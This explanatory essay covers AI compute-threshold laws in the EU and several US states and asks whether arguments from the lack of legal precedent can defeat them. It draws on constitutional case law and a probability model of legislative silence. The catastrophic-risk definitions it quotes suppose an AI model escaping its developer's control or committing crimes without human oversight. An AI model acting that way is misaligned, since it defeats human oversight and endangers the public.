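# How AI rules without historical precedent, such as compute thresholds, are justified and challenged

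## What compute thresholds are and in what sense they are new

A compute threshold is a number, set in law, for the amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence model. Above that number, the law presumes that the model carries a serious risk or places duties on its developer. Some proposals, which no country has adopted, would forbid the training. The European Union's AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois contain compute thresholds, as did a US executive order in force from October 2023 until January 2025. The thresholds are meant for the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and software agents. Legislators were concerned about harms such as cyberattacks that no human directs and help with building biological weapons.

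Legislators use computation as a measurable proxy for dangerous capability, which nobody can measure in a model that does not yet exist. A developer can estimate in advance how much computation a training run will take, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards. The law review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists both points as advantages of using compute. It also lists cost, because training at this scale costs millions of dollars and a high threshold therefore leaves out universities and small firms. The article treats a threshold as a filter that should lead to closer scrutiny, since compute does not track every risk. There is also dispute about how well compute tracks any risk.

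Critics also object that such rules have no counterpart in legal history. This is an argument from absence, the claim that a rule or power is unlawful because no earlier government used anything like it. Its strength depends on exactly what lacks precedent, and therefore on how the thresholds work.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The similar-looking unit FLOP/s measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to how fast it was going.

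For language models, engineers usually estimate the total with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, adding four more.

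Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, close to the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Then C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 that the American states chose. (Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those N should be that fraction.)

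The formula covers one pass of basic training, or pre-training, but the laws also count other compute, and they differ on what to include. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and noted that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The EU total also includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and the generation of synthetic training data. The state definitions add fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run, but do not mention synthetic data. The same model could therefore have a larger total under the EU rules than under the state ones. The developer in the example could use another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for later training before reaching the state threshold. That margin mattered little when later training took little compute, but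 it matters more now that developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

Thresholds are harder to apply when one company fine-tunes another's model. California's first attempt at a threshold, SB 1047, would have treated a fine-tuned covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, and the definition that the states later adopted has no such cutoff. On one reading of that definition, a small firm that lightly adapts a very large open model must count all the compute used to train the original.

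None of the laws counts inference, the computation a model performs when people use it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) calls this a gap, because a developer can make a model more capable by using more computation at that stage, without adding to the training total.

### The rules on the books

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023 under the Defense Production Act of 1950, set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. By then the EU had adopted its AI Act, in June 2024, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, ten times lower than the order's. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", but the presumption is rebuttable, meaning that the regulated party can disprove it.

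| Rule | Threshold | Revenue condition | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | None | Report training activity, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
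| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a public safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours; for large developers, a public safety framework and a disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
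| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The three state laws share most of their definitions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text that the Illinois Senate passed, defines a "foundation model" as one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training takes more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Whoever trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer", and a "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety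 and Education (RAISE)*, from the insurance publisher IRMI, gives the same 10^26 definition for New York. New York adopted that wording when the legislature repealed its first version of the law and replaced it with a new article, according to the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

Revenue therefore matters about as much as compute. In Illinois, any frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, intended uses and supported languages. Only a large developer must also write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, submit to audits and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue yet could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and have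 only the lighter duties.

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, confirms that the timing is split between 2027 and 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, compares the 72-hour reporting window with California's 15 days. The penalties are modest for companies of this size. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

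### No federal statute has displaced the state laws

Congress could override all three state laws but had not done so as of early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The later attempts came from the executive branch. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order of December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, a White House legislative framework in March 2026, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. None of these measures is a statute, though the task force can ask a court to strike down a state law.

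The leading bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would keep the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, although the text released in July prints it as "10✖26", which is literally 260. The bill would partly close the gap for laboratories with little revenue, because its middle tier starts at $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of AI spending over three years. An official in the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it.

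As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the three state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is reworking it to override only state laws that are less strict, and that her Republican co-author has not agreed to the change. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting developers comply through an equivalent federal standard, once the state has designated one.

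Utah's HB 286, which had the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million tier, failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Triggers and caps

Under every rule in the table, a developer that crosses the threshold may continue training but must meet reporting, evaluation or audit requirements. Illinois comes closest to a prohibition, because from January 2027 a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the developer only has to file a form and pay a fee, and no official has to approve the model.

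A cap forbids the training itself, and caps exist only in proposals, mostly for international treaties. In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring those above 10^22. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), put the limit at 10^27. The model in the worked example, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is 36 times the stricter cap and well below the looser one. The two caps differ by a factor of a thousand partly because Scher and colleagues want to stop well short of what developers have already built, and partly because there is little evidence for choosing such a number.

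Caps also need far more enforcement. A trigger relies on developers to count their own operations and report them, which large companies with public products mostly will. Under a cap, the parties that matter most are those that stay hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, with measures such as chip registries, on-site inspectors and remote kill-switches. It concludes that finding hidden facilities is the first task to fail as the threshold falls. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed, a site of this size needs more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP but only three days to reach 10^24.

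Rules that cap compute and rules that impose duties above a compute threshold use the same unit but have little else in common. A legal argument that a cap goes too far does not automatically apply to a duty to publish a safety framework, and a court's approval of a reporting duty would be weak support for a ban.

### Four meanings of "no precedent"

People who call compute thresholds unprecedented may mean that no earlier rule had this form. That was correct in October 2023 if the form is defined narrowly, as a legal duty that depends on training FLOP. Whether the claim holds depends on the level of generality, meaning how broadly one describes a past law or principle when comparing it with a new one. Laws that attach duties to the size or capacity of a machine are much older. Even the narrow claim weakens over time, because each legislature that copies the form gives the next one a precedent.

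A different complaint is that the government has never used a particular statute in this way. It could be made against Executive Order 14110, which relied on a 1950 law that Congress wrote with military supply in mind. It does not apply to California, New York, Illinois or the EU, whose legislatures passed new laws for the purpose.

The novelty may instead lie in the technology. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. Even at the lower rate, compute grows about a millionfold in ten years. A law passed in 2010 with a threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered no existing model. Lawyers call such developments changed circumstances, meaning facts that did not exist earlier, which explains why no earlier rule addressed them. This kind of novelty helps defenders of a threshold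 more than its critics.

Finally, the rules are new in the sense that nobody has experience of the harm they are meant to prevent. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's control. Legislators had no record of such disasters to show them how much training compute is dangerous. This is the most serious form of the objection because it challenges the choice of the number itself. The usual reply is that a government could get that data only by waiting until people had died. The state laws take a middle course by requiring disclosure, which burdens developers less than prohibition and produces some of the missing evidence. From 2029,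 Illinois's emergency management agency must publish yearly findings on safety incidents, along with any changes to the law it recommends. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank usually wary of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Executive Order 14110 was new in all of these respects. The Illinois statute, less than three years later, copied an existing form and relied on no older law. Only the technology and the lack of experience with its harms were still new.

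### Standards of review and the burden of proof

Whether any of this matters in court depends on the standard of review, which is how strong a justification the court demands. Most economic regulation in the United States faces only rational basis review, under which courts uphold a law if any conceivable legitimate reason supports it. Intermediate scrutiny requires the government to show that the law substantially advances an important interest, and strict scrutiny requires it to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the narrowest means. When an agency writes the rule, judges also ask whether the agency gave a reasoned explanation based on the evidence it had. EU courts apply proportionality, which requires a measure to suit its aim, go no further than necessary and not impose excessive burdens.

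The standard of review determines who bears the burden of proof. Under rational basis review, the challenger must rule out every conceivable justification, and the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that a legislature may act on rational speculation without evidence. Under strict scrutiny, the burden lies with the government. If neither side can prove whether models just above 10^26 FLOP are more dangerous than models just below, the legislature wins under rational basis review and probably loses under strict scrutiny. A few American constitutional tests require the government to produce a historical analogue, an older law showing that the modern one belongs to an accepted tradition. Under those tests, the government can have excellent evidence of danger and still lose because it cannot find such a law.

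## What the absence of earlier rules can and cannot prove

American judges also draw conclusions from the absence of earlier laws when no test requires a historical analogue. They do so mainly when a litigant claims that Congress lacks a power altogether, in disputes about federalism (the division of power between the national government and the states) or the separation of powers among Congress, the president and the courts. The argument could apply to a federal compute threshold such as the one in the FRONTIER Act. It hardly applies to the laws of California, New York and Illinois, because state legislatures, unlike Congress, do not need a power listed in the federal Constitution to pass laws.

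### How a remark became a warning sign

In *Debunking Antinovelty* (2017), the law professor Leah Litman traced the argument to *New York v. United States* (1992). Congress had told states to either regulate radioactive waste as it directed or take ownership of the waste. The Supreme Court struck down this provision because it read the Constitution as letting Congress regulate individuals, not state governments. The Court added that the provision appeared to be unique, which distinguished it from laws the Court did not want to disturb, such as federal grants with conditions attached.

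In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court used the absence of similar earlier laws as a reason to reject a new one. A federal gun law required local police chiefs to run background checks on handgun buyers. Justice Scalia conceded that no constitutional text settled the matter and turned to historical practice. If earlier Congresses had avoided such a "highly attractive power", he wrote, the Court had reason to believe that people thought the power did not exist. This inference depends on the premise that Congress would have wanted the power, which can be checked. Two years later, in *Alden v. Maine* (1999), the Court drew the same conclusion about lawsuits against states but left out that premise.

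By *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court was counting a law's novelty against it without relying on what earlier Congresses had believed. The case concerned a board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission could remove the board's members, and only for good cause, while the president could likewise remove the commissioners only for cause. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that perhaps the "most telling indication of the severe constitutional problem" was the lack of historical precedent. He took the line from a dissent that Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, had written in the same case. Neither of them explained why a lack of precedent should count against a law.

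Roberts repeated the line but softened it in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), which concerned the Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy health insurance. He wrote that novelty is not necessarily fatal, since "there is a first time for everything", but that a new conception of federal power should at least make the Court pause. He rejected the government's arguments based on the power to regulate commerce but upheld the requirement as a tax. The requirement was equally new under both powers, so its novelty alone cannot have decided the case.

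Lawyers noticed the trend. Only one of the two main opening briefs against the gun law in *Printz* mentioned the law's novelty, and only once, while the states' brief in *NFIB* used the word "unprecedented" 21 times, by Litman's count. Lawyers had also complained of novelty decades earlier. Justice Ginsburg's dissent in *NFIB* cited losing briefs that did so in landmark cases, including *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), on federal wheat quotas, and *Katzenbach v. McClung* (1964), on racial discrimination in restaurants.

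The Court has since used the argument more often. *The Presumption Against Novelty in the Roberts Court's Separation-of-Powers Case Law* (2024), a student Note in the *Harvard Law Review*, finds it in cases on all three branches and concludes that it now works as a presumption against new statutes and regulations. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), for instance, the majority objected that a consumer protection agency with a single director whom the president could not freely dismiss was a novel impediment to presidential oversight. Justice Kagan replied that the majority's own opinion was novel.

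The Court does not apply the presumption consistently. In *Virginia Office for Protection and Advocacy v. Stewart* (2011), it allowed a state agency to sue officials of the same state. It explained that the conditions for such a suit rarely occur together, so the lack of earlier examples proved nothing.

### Litman's rebuttal

The argument from absence depends on the assumption that a Congress with a power will use it. Litman gives several reasons to doubt this, starting with the difficulty of passing any federal law. A bill needs the House, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoes it, and a committee chair can stop it before anyone votes. Over the three decades before her article, Congress passed between 1 and 7 per cent of the bills its members introduced. Legislators also run out of time, trade one bill for another or wait for a broader reform.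 Scalia made much the same point in a 1987 dissent about a civil rights statute, writing that Congress may fail to act because its members cannot agree, do not know about the issue, do not care or lack courage.

Congress also avoids passing laws that it expects judges to strike down. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the Supreme Court suggested that Congress could not make states carry out federal law, and no Supreme Court opinion challenged that suggestion for more than a century. A legislature that followed it would have left the power unused regardless of its own reading of the Constitution. When the *Printz* majority later cited that restraint as evidence that Congress lacked the power, it was partly counting the Court's own earlier opinion a second time.

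It is also unclear whether early Congresses found the power in *Printz* attractive. Alexander Hamilton expected state officers to administer federal law badly, and other supporters of a strong national government shared his doubts. Early Congresses may have avoided the method because they thought it would not work, rather than because they thought it was unconstitutional.

Another of Litman's reasons, that facts change, matters most for compute thresholds. Congress could not regulate telephones, nuclear weapons or the internet before they existed. Litman adds that new subjects often call for new methods, which answers a defender of the presumption who might accept new subjects but still distrust new methods. Import duties suited salt and sugar in 1800 but would be a poor way to regulate driverless cars. A compute threshold is new in both subject and method, and the method follows from the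 subject because training compute is one of the few things about a future model that a regulator can measure.

Her list also includes changes in policy goals, in the electorate and in how Congress drafts laws, any of which can produce a statute without precedent. The presumption would also have counted against many laws that few people now question, such as the first federal antitrust law, which Congress passed in 1890, and the Animal Welfare Act of 1966.

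Even if earlier Congresses did avoid a law because they thought it unconstitutional, their belief does not prove that it was. Congress can misjudge its powers when it declines to legislate, just as it does when it passes laws. Litman adds that several of the Justices who joined these opinions refuse to consider legislators' beliefs when they interpret ordinary statutes.

The more respectable defence of the presumption comes from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who trusted long practice over abstract theory. On this view, law should change gradually, and a sharp departure deserves suspicion even if nobody can prove it wrong. Litman accepts that a law in force for generations has proved workable and that people have arranged their affairs around it. But an untried law has no record either way, and few people plan around its absence. Burke's reasoning therefore supports keeping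 old statutes better than it supports striking down new ones. The 2024 Harvard Note makes a related complaint, that judges who claim to slow down change have themselves upset long-standing assumptions about how the branches of government relate.

She sees only one modest use for novelty. Once a court has found a law unconstitutional on other grounds, the law's novelty can reassure the judges that their ruling will not invalidate many similar statutes. The Court used novelty in a similar way in 1992.

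Her argument is strongest when Congress has gone only a short time without using a tool. The difficulty of legislating explains why Congress did not pass a given bill in a given year, but it explains less well why Congress never used a tool it plainly wanted in two centuries of passing thousands of other laws. She replies that judges are bad at telling which tools Congress wanted, and *Printz* supports her. That is a reason to check whether Congress wanted the tool, but not to ignore its long failure to use it if it did.

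### Solum's "second best"

Lawrence Solum, a leading theorist of originalism (the view that the Constitution's meaning became fixed when the people ratified it), objected that she had misunderstood one version of the argument, which he called "an originalist second best". According to this version, the Supreme Court has already let Congress go beyond its original powers, above all since the New Deal of the 1930s, and undoing all of that would cause chaos. Courts should therefore leave existing programmes alone and test only new assertions of power, striking down a new law only if it conflicts with the original meaning.

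On the legal blog Take Care, Litman replied that her article had a section on this version, and that in practice it differs little from a plain ban on new laws. The theory applies only where its supporters think existing precedent departs from the original meaning, so a new statute in such an area will usually lose if judges set the precedents aside. She also called the line arbitrary. The consumer agency's challengers could not show that its structure left the president with less control than the structures of older agencies that they had to accept. If practical reasons justify keeping the old departures, she argued, courts should ask whether the same reasons support the new law.

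Solum's version avoids the weakest step in the case law because it does not treat the absence of earlier laws as evidence. Novelty only determines which laws judges examine under the stricter standard, and the original meaning determines whether those laws are constitutional. Its supporters therefore need an independent argument that a federal compute threshold exceeds the power to regulate commerce as people understood it in 1788, because the fact that no one regulated computation then does not show this.

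### Silence on both sides of a case

Both a law's challenger and the government defending it can argue from the absence of historical evidence. *Historical Absence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2026), another *Harvard Law Review* Note, calls the challenger's use offensive and the government's defensive. The challenger argues that the law is invalid because no founding-era evidence shows that the Constitution permitted such a law. The government argues that it is valid because no evidence shows that anyone at the founding thought such laws suspect. Both arguments can be available on the same facts. Because early Americans had no computers, a company could truthfully say that no early American government limited how much calculation a person might do, and the government could truthfully say that no early American claimed a right to unlimited calculation.

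*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), on political spending by corporations, produced a stalemate of this kind. Justice Stevens wrote that there was no evidence that the founders thought the First Amendment would rule out special limits on corporations. Justice Scalia answered that Stevens had not found even an isolated statement that the amendment excluded corporations. Neither disputed that the record was thin, but they disagreed about who had to supply the missing evidence, and the Court had no rule on that. *Historical Absence and Constitutional Interpretation* treats this as the central defect of such arguments, because the choice of who bears the burden of proof largely determines who wins.

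The Note also gives an example in which the absence of earlier laws is misleading. California bans gun magazines that hold more than ten rounds. In *Duncan v. Bonta*, a dissenting appeals court judge objected that the country had no long-standing prohibitions on guns and magazines with that capacity. The political scientist Robert Spitzer later pointed out that reliable and affordable multi-shot guns did not exist until the revolvers of the 1830s, so earlier legislatures had no such guns to prohibit.

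To prevent such errors the Note asks higher courts to state three things: which side bears the burden, whether silence decided the case or merely supported the result, and at what level of generality they compared old laws with new ones. Lower courts could then read a precedent narrowly when historians turn up the missing evidence, provided that

- the narrower reading is a reasonable one,
- silence decided the earlier case,
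- the new evidence fits the level of generality that the higher court stated, and
- the evidence is substantial.

These proposals would make the reasoning easier to check, but they would not specify which side should bear the burden, so two courts could both follow them and still reach opposite results on a compute threshold.

Justice Barrett, an originalist, has criticised the underlying assumption in terms close to Litman's. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a law that disarms people under domestic-violence restraining orders, although no founding-era law closely matched it. It was applying the test from *Bruen* (2022), which requires the government to show that a gun law fits the country's historical tradition. In a concurrence, Barrett warned that demanding too close a match would assume that founding-era legislatures regulated as much as they were allowed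 to, and so impose a "use it or lose it" view of legislative power. She was writing about gun rights, not the powers of Congress, but the mistaken premise is the same.

A court that gets this wrong would also make later rules harder to defend. Girgis (2023), in *Living Traditionalism*, studied cases in which the Court relied on political practices that arose after ratification, and found that such rulings work like a ratchet. The Court reads current practices into the Constitution, and its precedent then stops legislatures from changing them, so the law depends on which practices happened to exist when the first case arrived. A ruling against the first federal compute threshold for lack of predecessors would have this effect in an extreme form, because it would ensure that the next threshold also lacked predecessors.

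### Two recent tests

In *CFPB v. CFSA* (2024), the Supreme Court declined to treat novelty as enough to strike down a law. The case concerned the same consumer agency, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of from yearly votes in Congress. An appeals court had called this arrangement unprecedented and struck it down. The Court reversed by seven votes to two, over a dissent by Justice Alito that stressed how new the scheme was. Justice Thomas's majority opinion held that a law is an appropriation under the Constitution if it names a source of money and its purposes. The challengers lost because they had no defensible theory of why the Appropriations Clause required more, as shown in the passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Anyone who attacked a federal compute threshold as unprecedented would likewise have to say which clause it violates and why.

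Although novelty can count against a law, long use does not always protect one. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress may not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and it overruled a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor* (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The protection it struck down dated from 1914. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the majority described the president's removal power as a long-standing principle and *Humphrey's Executor* as an anomaly.

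On the same day, the Court let a governor of the Federal Reserve stay in office while she contested her dismissal. FEDmanager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power* quotes Roberts, who set the Federal Reserve apart because of its "distinct historical tradition", which he traced to the two national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Congress created the Federal Reserve itself in 1913, only a year before the Federal Trade Commission, so the Court distinguished the two by the predecessors it was willing to recognise rather than by their age. In The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026), Peter Shane objects that the *Slaughter* majority dismissed evidence that early Congresses thought they could make some agencies independent of the president. If he is right, the presence or absence of earlier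 practice matters less in these cases than which practices the judges choose to count.

In a related line of cases, such as *Learning Resources v. Trump*, on tariffs, courts ask whether an old statute gives the president or an agency a power that nobody had claimed under it before. In these cases, the absence of earlier claims is evidence about what the statute means, not about the limits of the Constitution.

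### Putting numbers on silence

Probability theory offers a way to say how much a silence is worth. The measure is a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(silence | power lacking) / P(silence | power exists)

The ratio's numerator is the probability that no earlier Congress would have passed such a law if Congress lacks the power, and its denominator is the same probability if Congress has the power. The updated odds that Congress lacks the power are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the absence of earlier laws was equally likely either way, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

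What follows is an illustration with invented figures, not an estimate for any real power. Each Congress lasts two years. Let n be the number of Congresses in which the law would have made sense. Let p be the chance that any one of them would pass it if the power exists, and q the chance that one would pass it if the power is lacking. The second figure is above zero because Congress sometimes oversteps. If each Congress decides independently, then

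LR = (1 − q)^n / (1 − p)^n

Suppose a power would have been useful throughout two centuries, but nobody used it. Suppose also that there were n = 100 occasions to use it, and that the chance of use on each was p = 3 per cent if the power exists and q = 0.2 per cent if it does not. The probability that nobody would ever use it is then 0.998^100, or about 0.82, if the power is lacking, and 0.97^100, or about 0.05, if it exists. Disuse is therefore about 17 times as likely if the power is lacking. A judge who began with a 10 per cent suspicion that the power was lacking (odds of 1 to 9) should now put it at about 66 per cent. With figures like these, Scalia's inference in *Printz* would be sound.

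The same calculation can be applied to a federal duty on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Nobody could carry out such a run for almost all of American history, so the first 117 Congresses, which sat from 1789 to the start of 2023, would have been silent whether or not the power exists, and they contribute a factor of 1. Counting generously, two Congresses since then have had a reason to act. With the same p and q, the ratio is (0.998/0.97)^2, or about 1.06, and the judge's suspicion rises from 10 per cent to 10.5.

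| Illustration (q = 0.2% throughout) | Congresses that could have acted | Chance that each would act if the power exists | Ratio | A 10% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long useful, never used | 100 | 3% | 17 | 66% |
| The same, but such laws rarely pass | 100 | 0.5% | 1.4 | 13% |
| The same as the first, but half of all past laws are lost from the record | 100 | 3% | 4.1 | 31% |
| Duty on training runs above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 3% | 1.06 | 10.5% |
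| The same, with a Congress eager to act | 2 | 20% | 1.6 | 15% |

Silence is informative when legislatures had the opportunity to pass a law, a motive to pass it, and records good enough to show whether they did. Opportunity raises n, and legislatures had no earlier opportunity to adopt a compute threshold. Motive raises p, and Litman's points about crowded calendars and hostile committees are reasons to think p was low. In the second row of the table, the silence is just as long, but the lower p reduces the ratio from 17 to 1.4. Records are seldom a problem for acts of Congress, which survive in full, but they are a serious problem for town ordinances and for what ordinary people in 1791 took a phrase to mean.

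The formula can also represent her objection about belief and truth. If legislators cannot reliably tell where their powers end, they will pass forbidden laws about as often as permitted ones. Then q equals p, and the ratio is 1 however long legislatures go without passing such a law.

The model makes the argument from absence look too strong in one way, because it treats each Congress as an independent decision. But the same obstacles persist for decades, and one discouraging opinion such as *Prigg* can deter fifty Congresses in a row. If a hundred Congresses that passed no such rule amount to only ten independent decisions, the ratio in the first example falls from 17 to 1.3.

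The ratio also depends on how broadly a predecessor is defined. If the older laws on machine capacity count, there is no absence of earlier rules to explain.

Now that large training runs are possible, the ratio for compute will rise slowly with each further Congress that declines to regulate them. At 3 per cent per Congress, it would reach about 2.2 after another fifty years without a federal threshold.

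## When changed circumstances justify a new rule

New technology can explain why a rule has no precedent without showing that the rule is needed, because existing law may handle the new facts well enough. American courts have faced this problem most often under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires the police to get a warrant first. Since 2001, the Supreme Court has several times considered the purpose of an established rule and changed the rule where a new device defeated that purpose. These decisions do not directly support AI laws, because they restrict the government while a compute threshold extends its reach, but they show how an argument from changed circumstances can succeed.

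### Heat, phones and location records

In 1992 federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under lamps in his Oregon home. They pointed a thermal imager at the house from a parked car and found that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. Under the rule then in force, looking at a house from the street did not count as a search, because the officers had not gone in. That rule kept homes private only because people can't see through walls, and the imager revealed activity inside without anyone entering. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that police carry out a search when they use a device "not in general public use" to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have found out only by going in. Justice Scalia wrote that he aimed to preserve the degree of privacy people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted.

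*Riley v. California* (2014) concerned the rule that police who arrest someone may search whatever the person is carrying. Courts had justified the rule because a suspect might have a weapon or destroy evidence, and in 1973 the Supreme Court applied it to a cigarette packet containing heroin. San Diego police applied it to David Riley's smartphone, where they found a photograph that helped tie him to a shooting. Neither justification applies to the data on a phone. Data cannot injure an officer, and police who hold the phone can usually stop the owner from deleting anything. Searches had also become far more intrusive, because a 16-gigabyte phone could hold millions of pages of text. The Court unanimously required a warrant to search phones but left the old rule in place for wallets and handbags.

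In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of robberies had obtained Timothy Carpenter's location records from his phone companies without a warrant. The records logged his position 101 times a day on average. Two older rules counted against his claim to privacy. Under *United States v. Knotts* (1983), drivers on public roads could not expect to keep their movements private, so police could follow a car using a radio beeper. Under the third-party doctrine, people gave up their privacy in information they handed to a business, such as cheques given to a bank or numbers dialled through a telephone company.

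The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) recalled that following a suspect for a long period used to be so difficult and costly that police rarely did it. Phone records let police easily reconstruct anyone's past movements. People could also hardly take part in modern life without a phone, so they had not chosen to share their location in the way a bank customer chooses to write a cheque. The *Carpenter* Court held, by five votes to four, that police carry out a search when they obtain seven days of such records.

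In each case, both the written rule and a practical obstacle had protected people. Walls blocked the view, pockets held only a few papers, and police departments could not afford to follow everyone. Once the obstacle disappeared, the same written rule protected people much less.

### The geofence case

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then fuller data on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that he could not expect privacy in two hours of data that he had voluntarily let Google collect.

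In June 2026 the Court held by a 6–3 vote (SCOTUSblog, *Chatrie v. United States*, 2026) that the police had carried out a search. Google's records were more revealing than those in *Carpenter* because they located a phone to within about 20 metres some 720 times a day. Justice Kagan's majority opinion refused to exempt short periods, partly because officers could pick the few hours they wanted from a complete record. The ruling extended the law. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) contrasts the days or months of records in *Carpenter* with the few hours in this case.

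Chatrie may still lose. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause at each step. Even if the warrant was defective, judges may admit evidence that officers gathered while relying on it in good faith.

Kagan presented the result as an application of existing principle: "That database is new, but the principle covering it is not." Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, thought the Court could have reached it with older methods. The amendment protects a person's "effects", a word that meant personal property in 1791, and he saw no reason for it to exclude an electronic diary of someone's travels. If he is right, a change in facts may require only a careful reading of general words.

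Justice Alito objected in dissent that the Court had ruled on an obsolete technique. Google had moved the records from its own servers to users' devices in July 2025, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. A legislator who ties a rule to the current design of a technology also risks regulating something obsolete. Alito also argued that legislatures have the main responsibility for regulating new investigative methods. That argument helps defenders of compute thresholds, since elected legislatures wrote all the thresholds now in law.

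### Kerr's theory of adjustment

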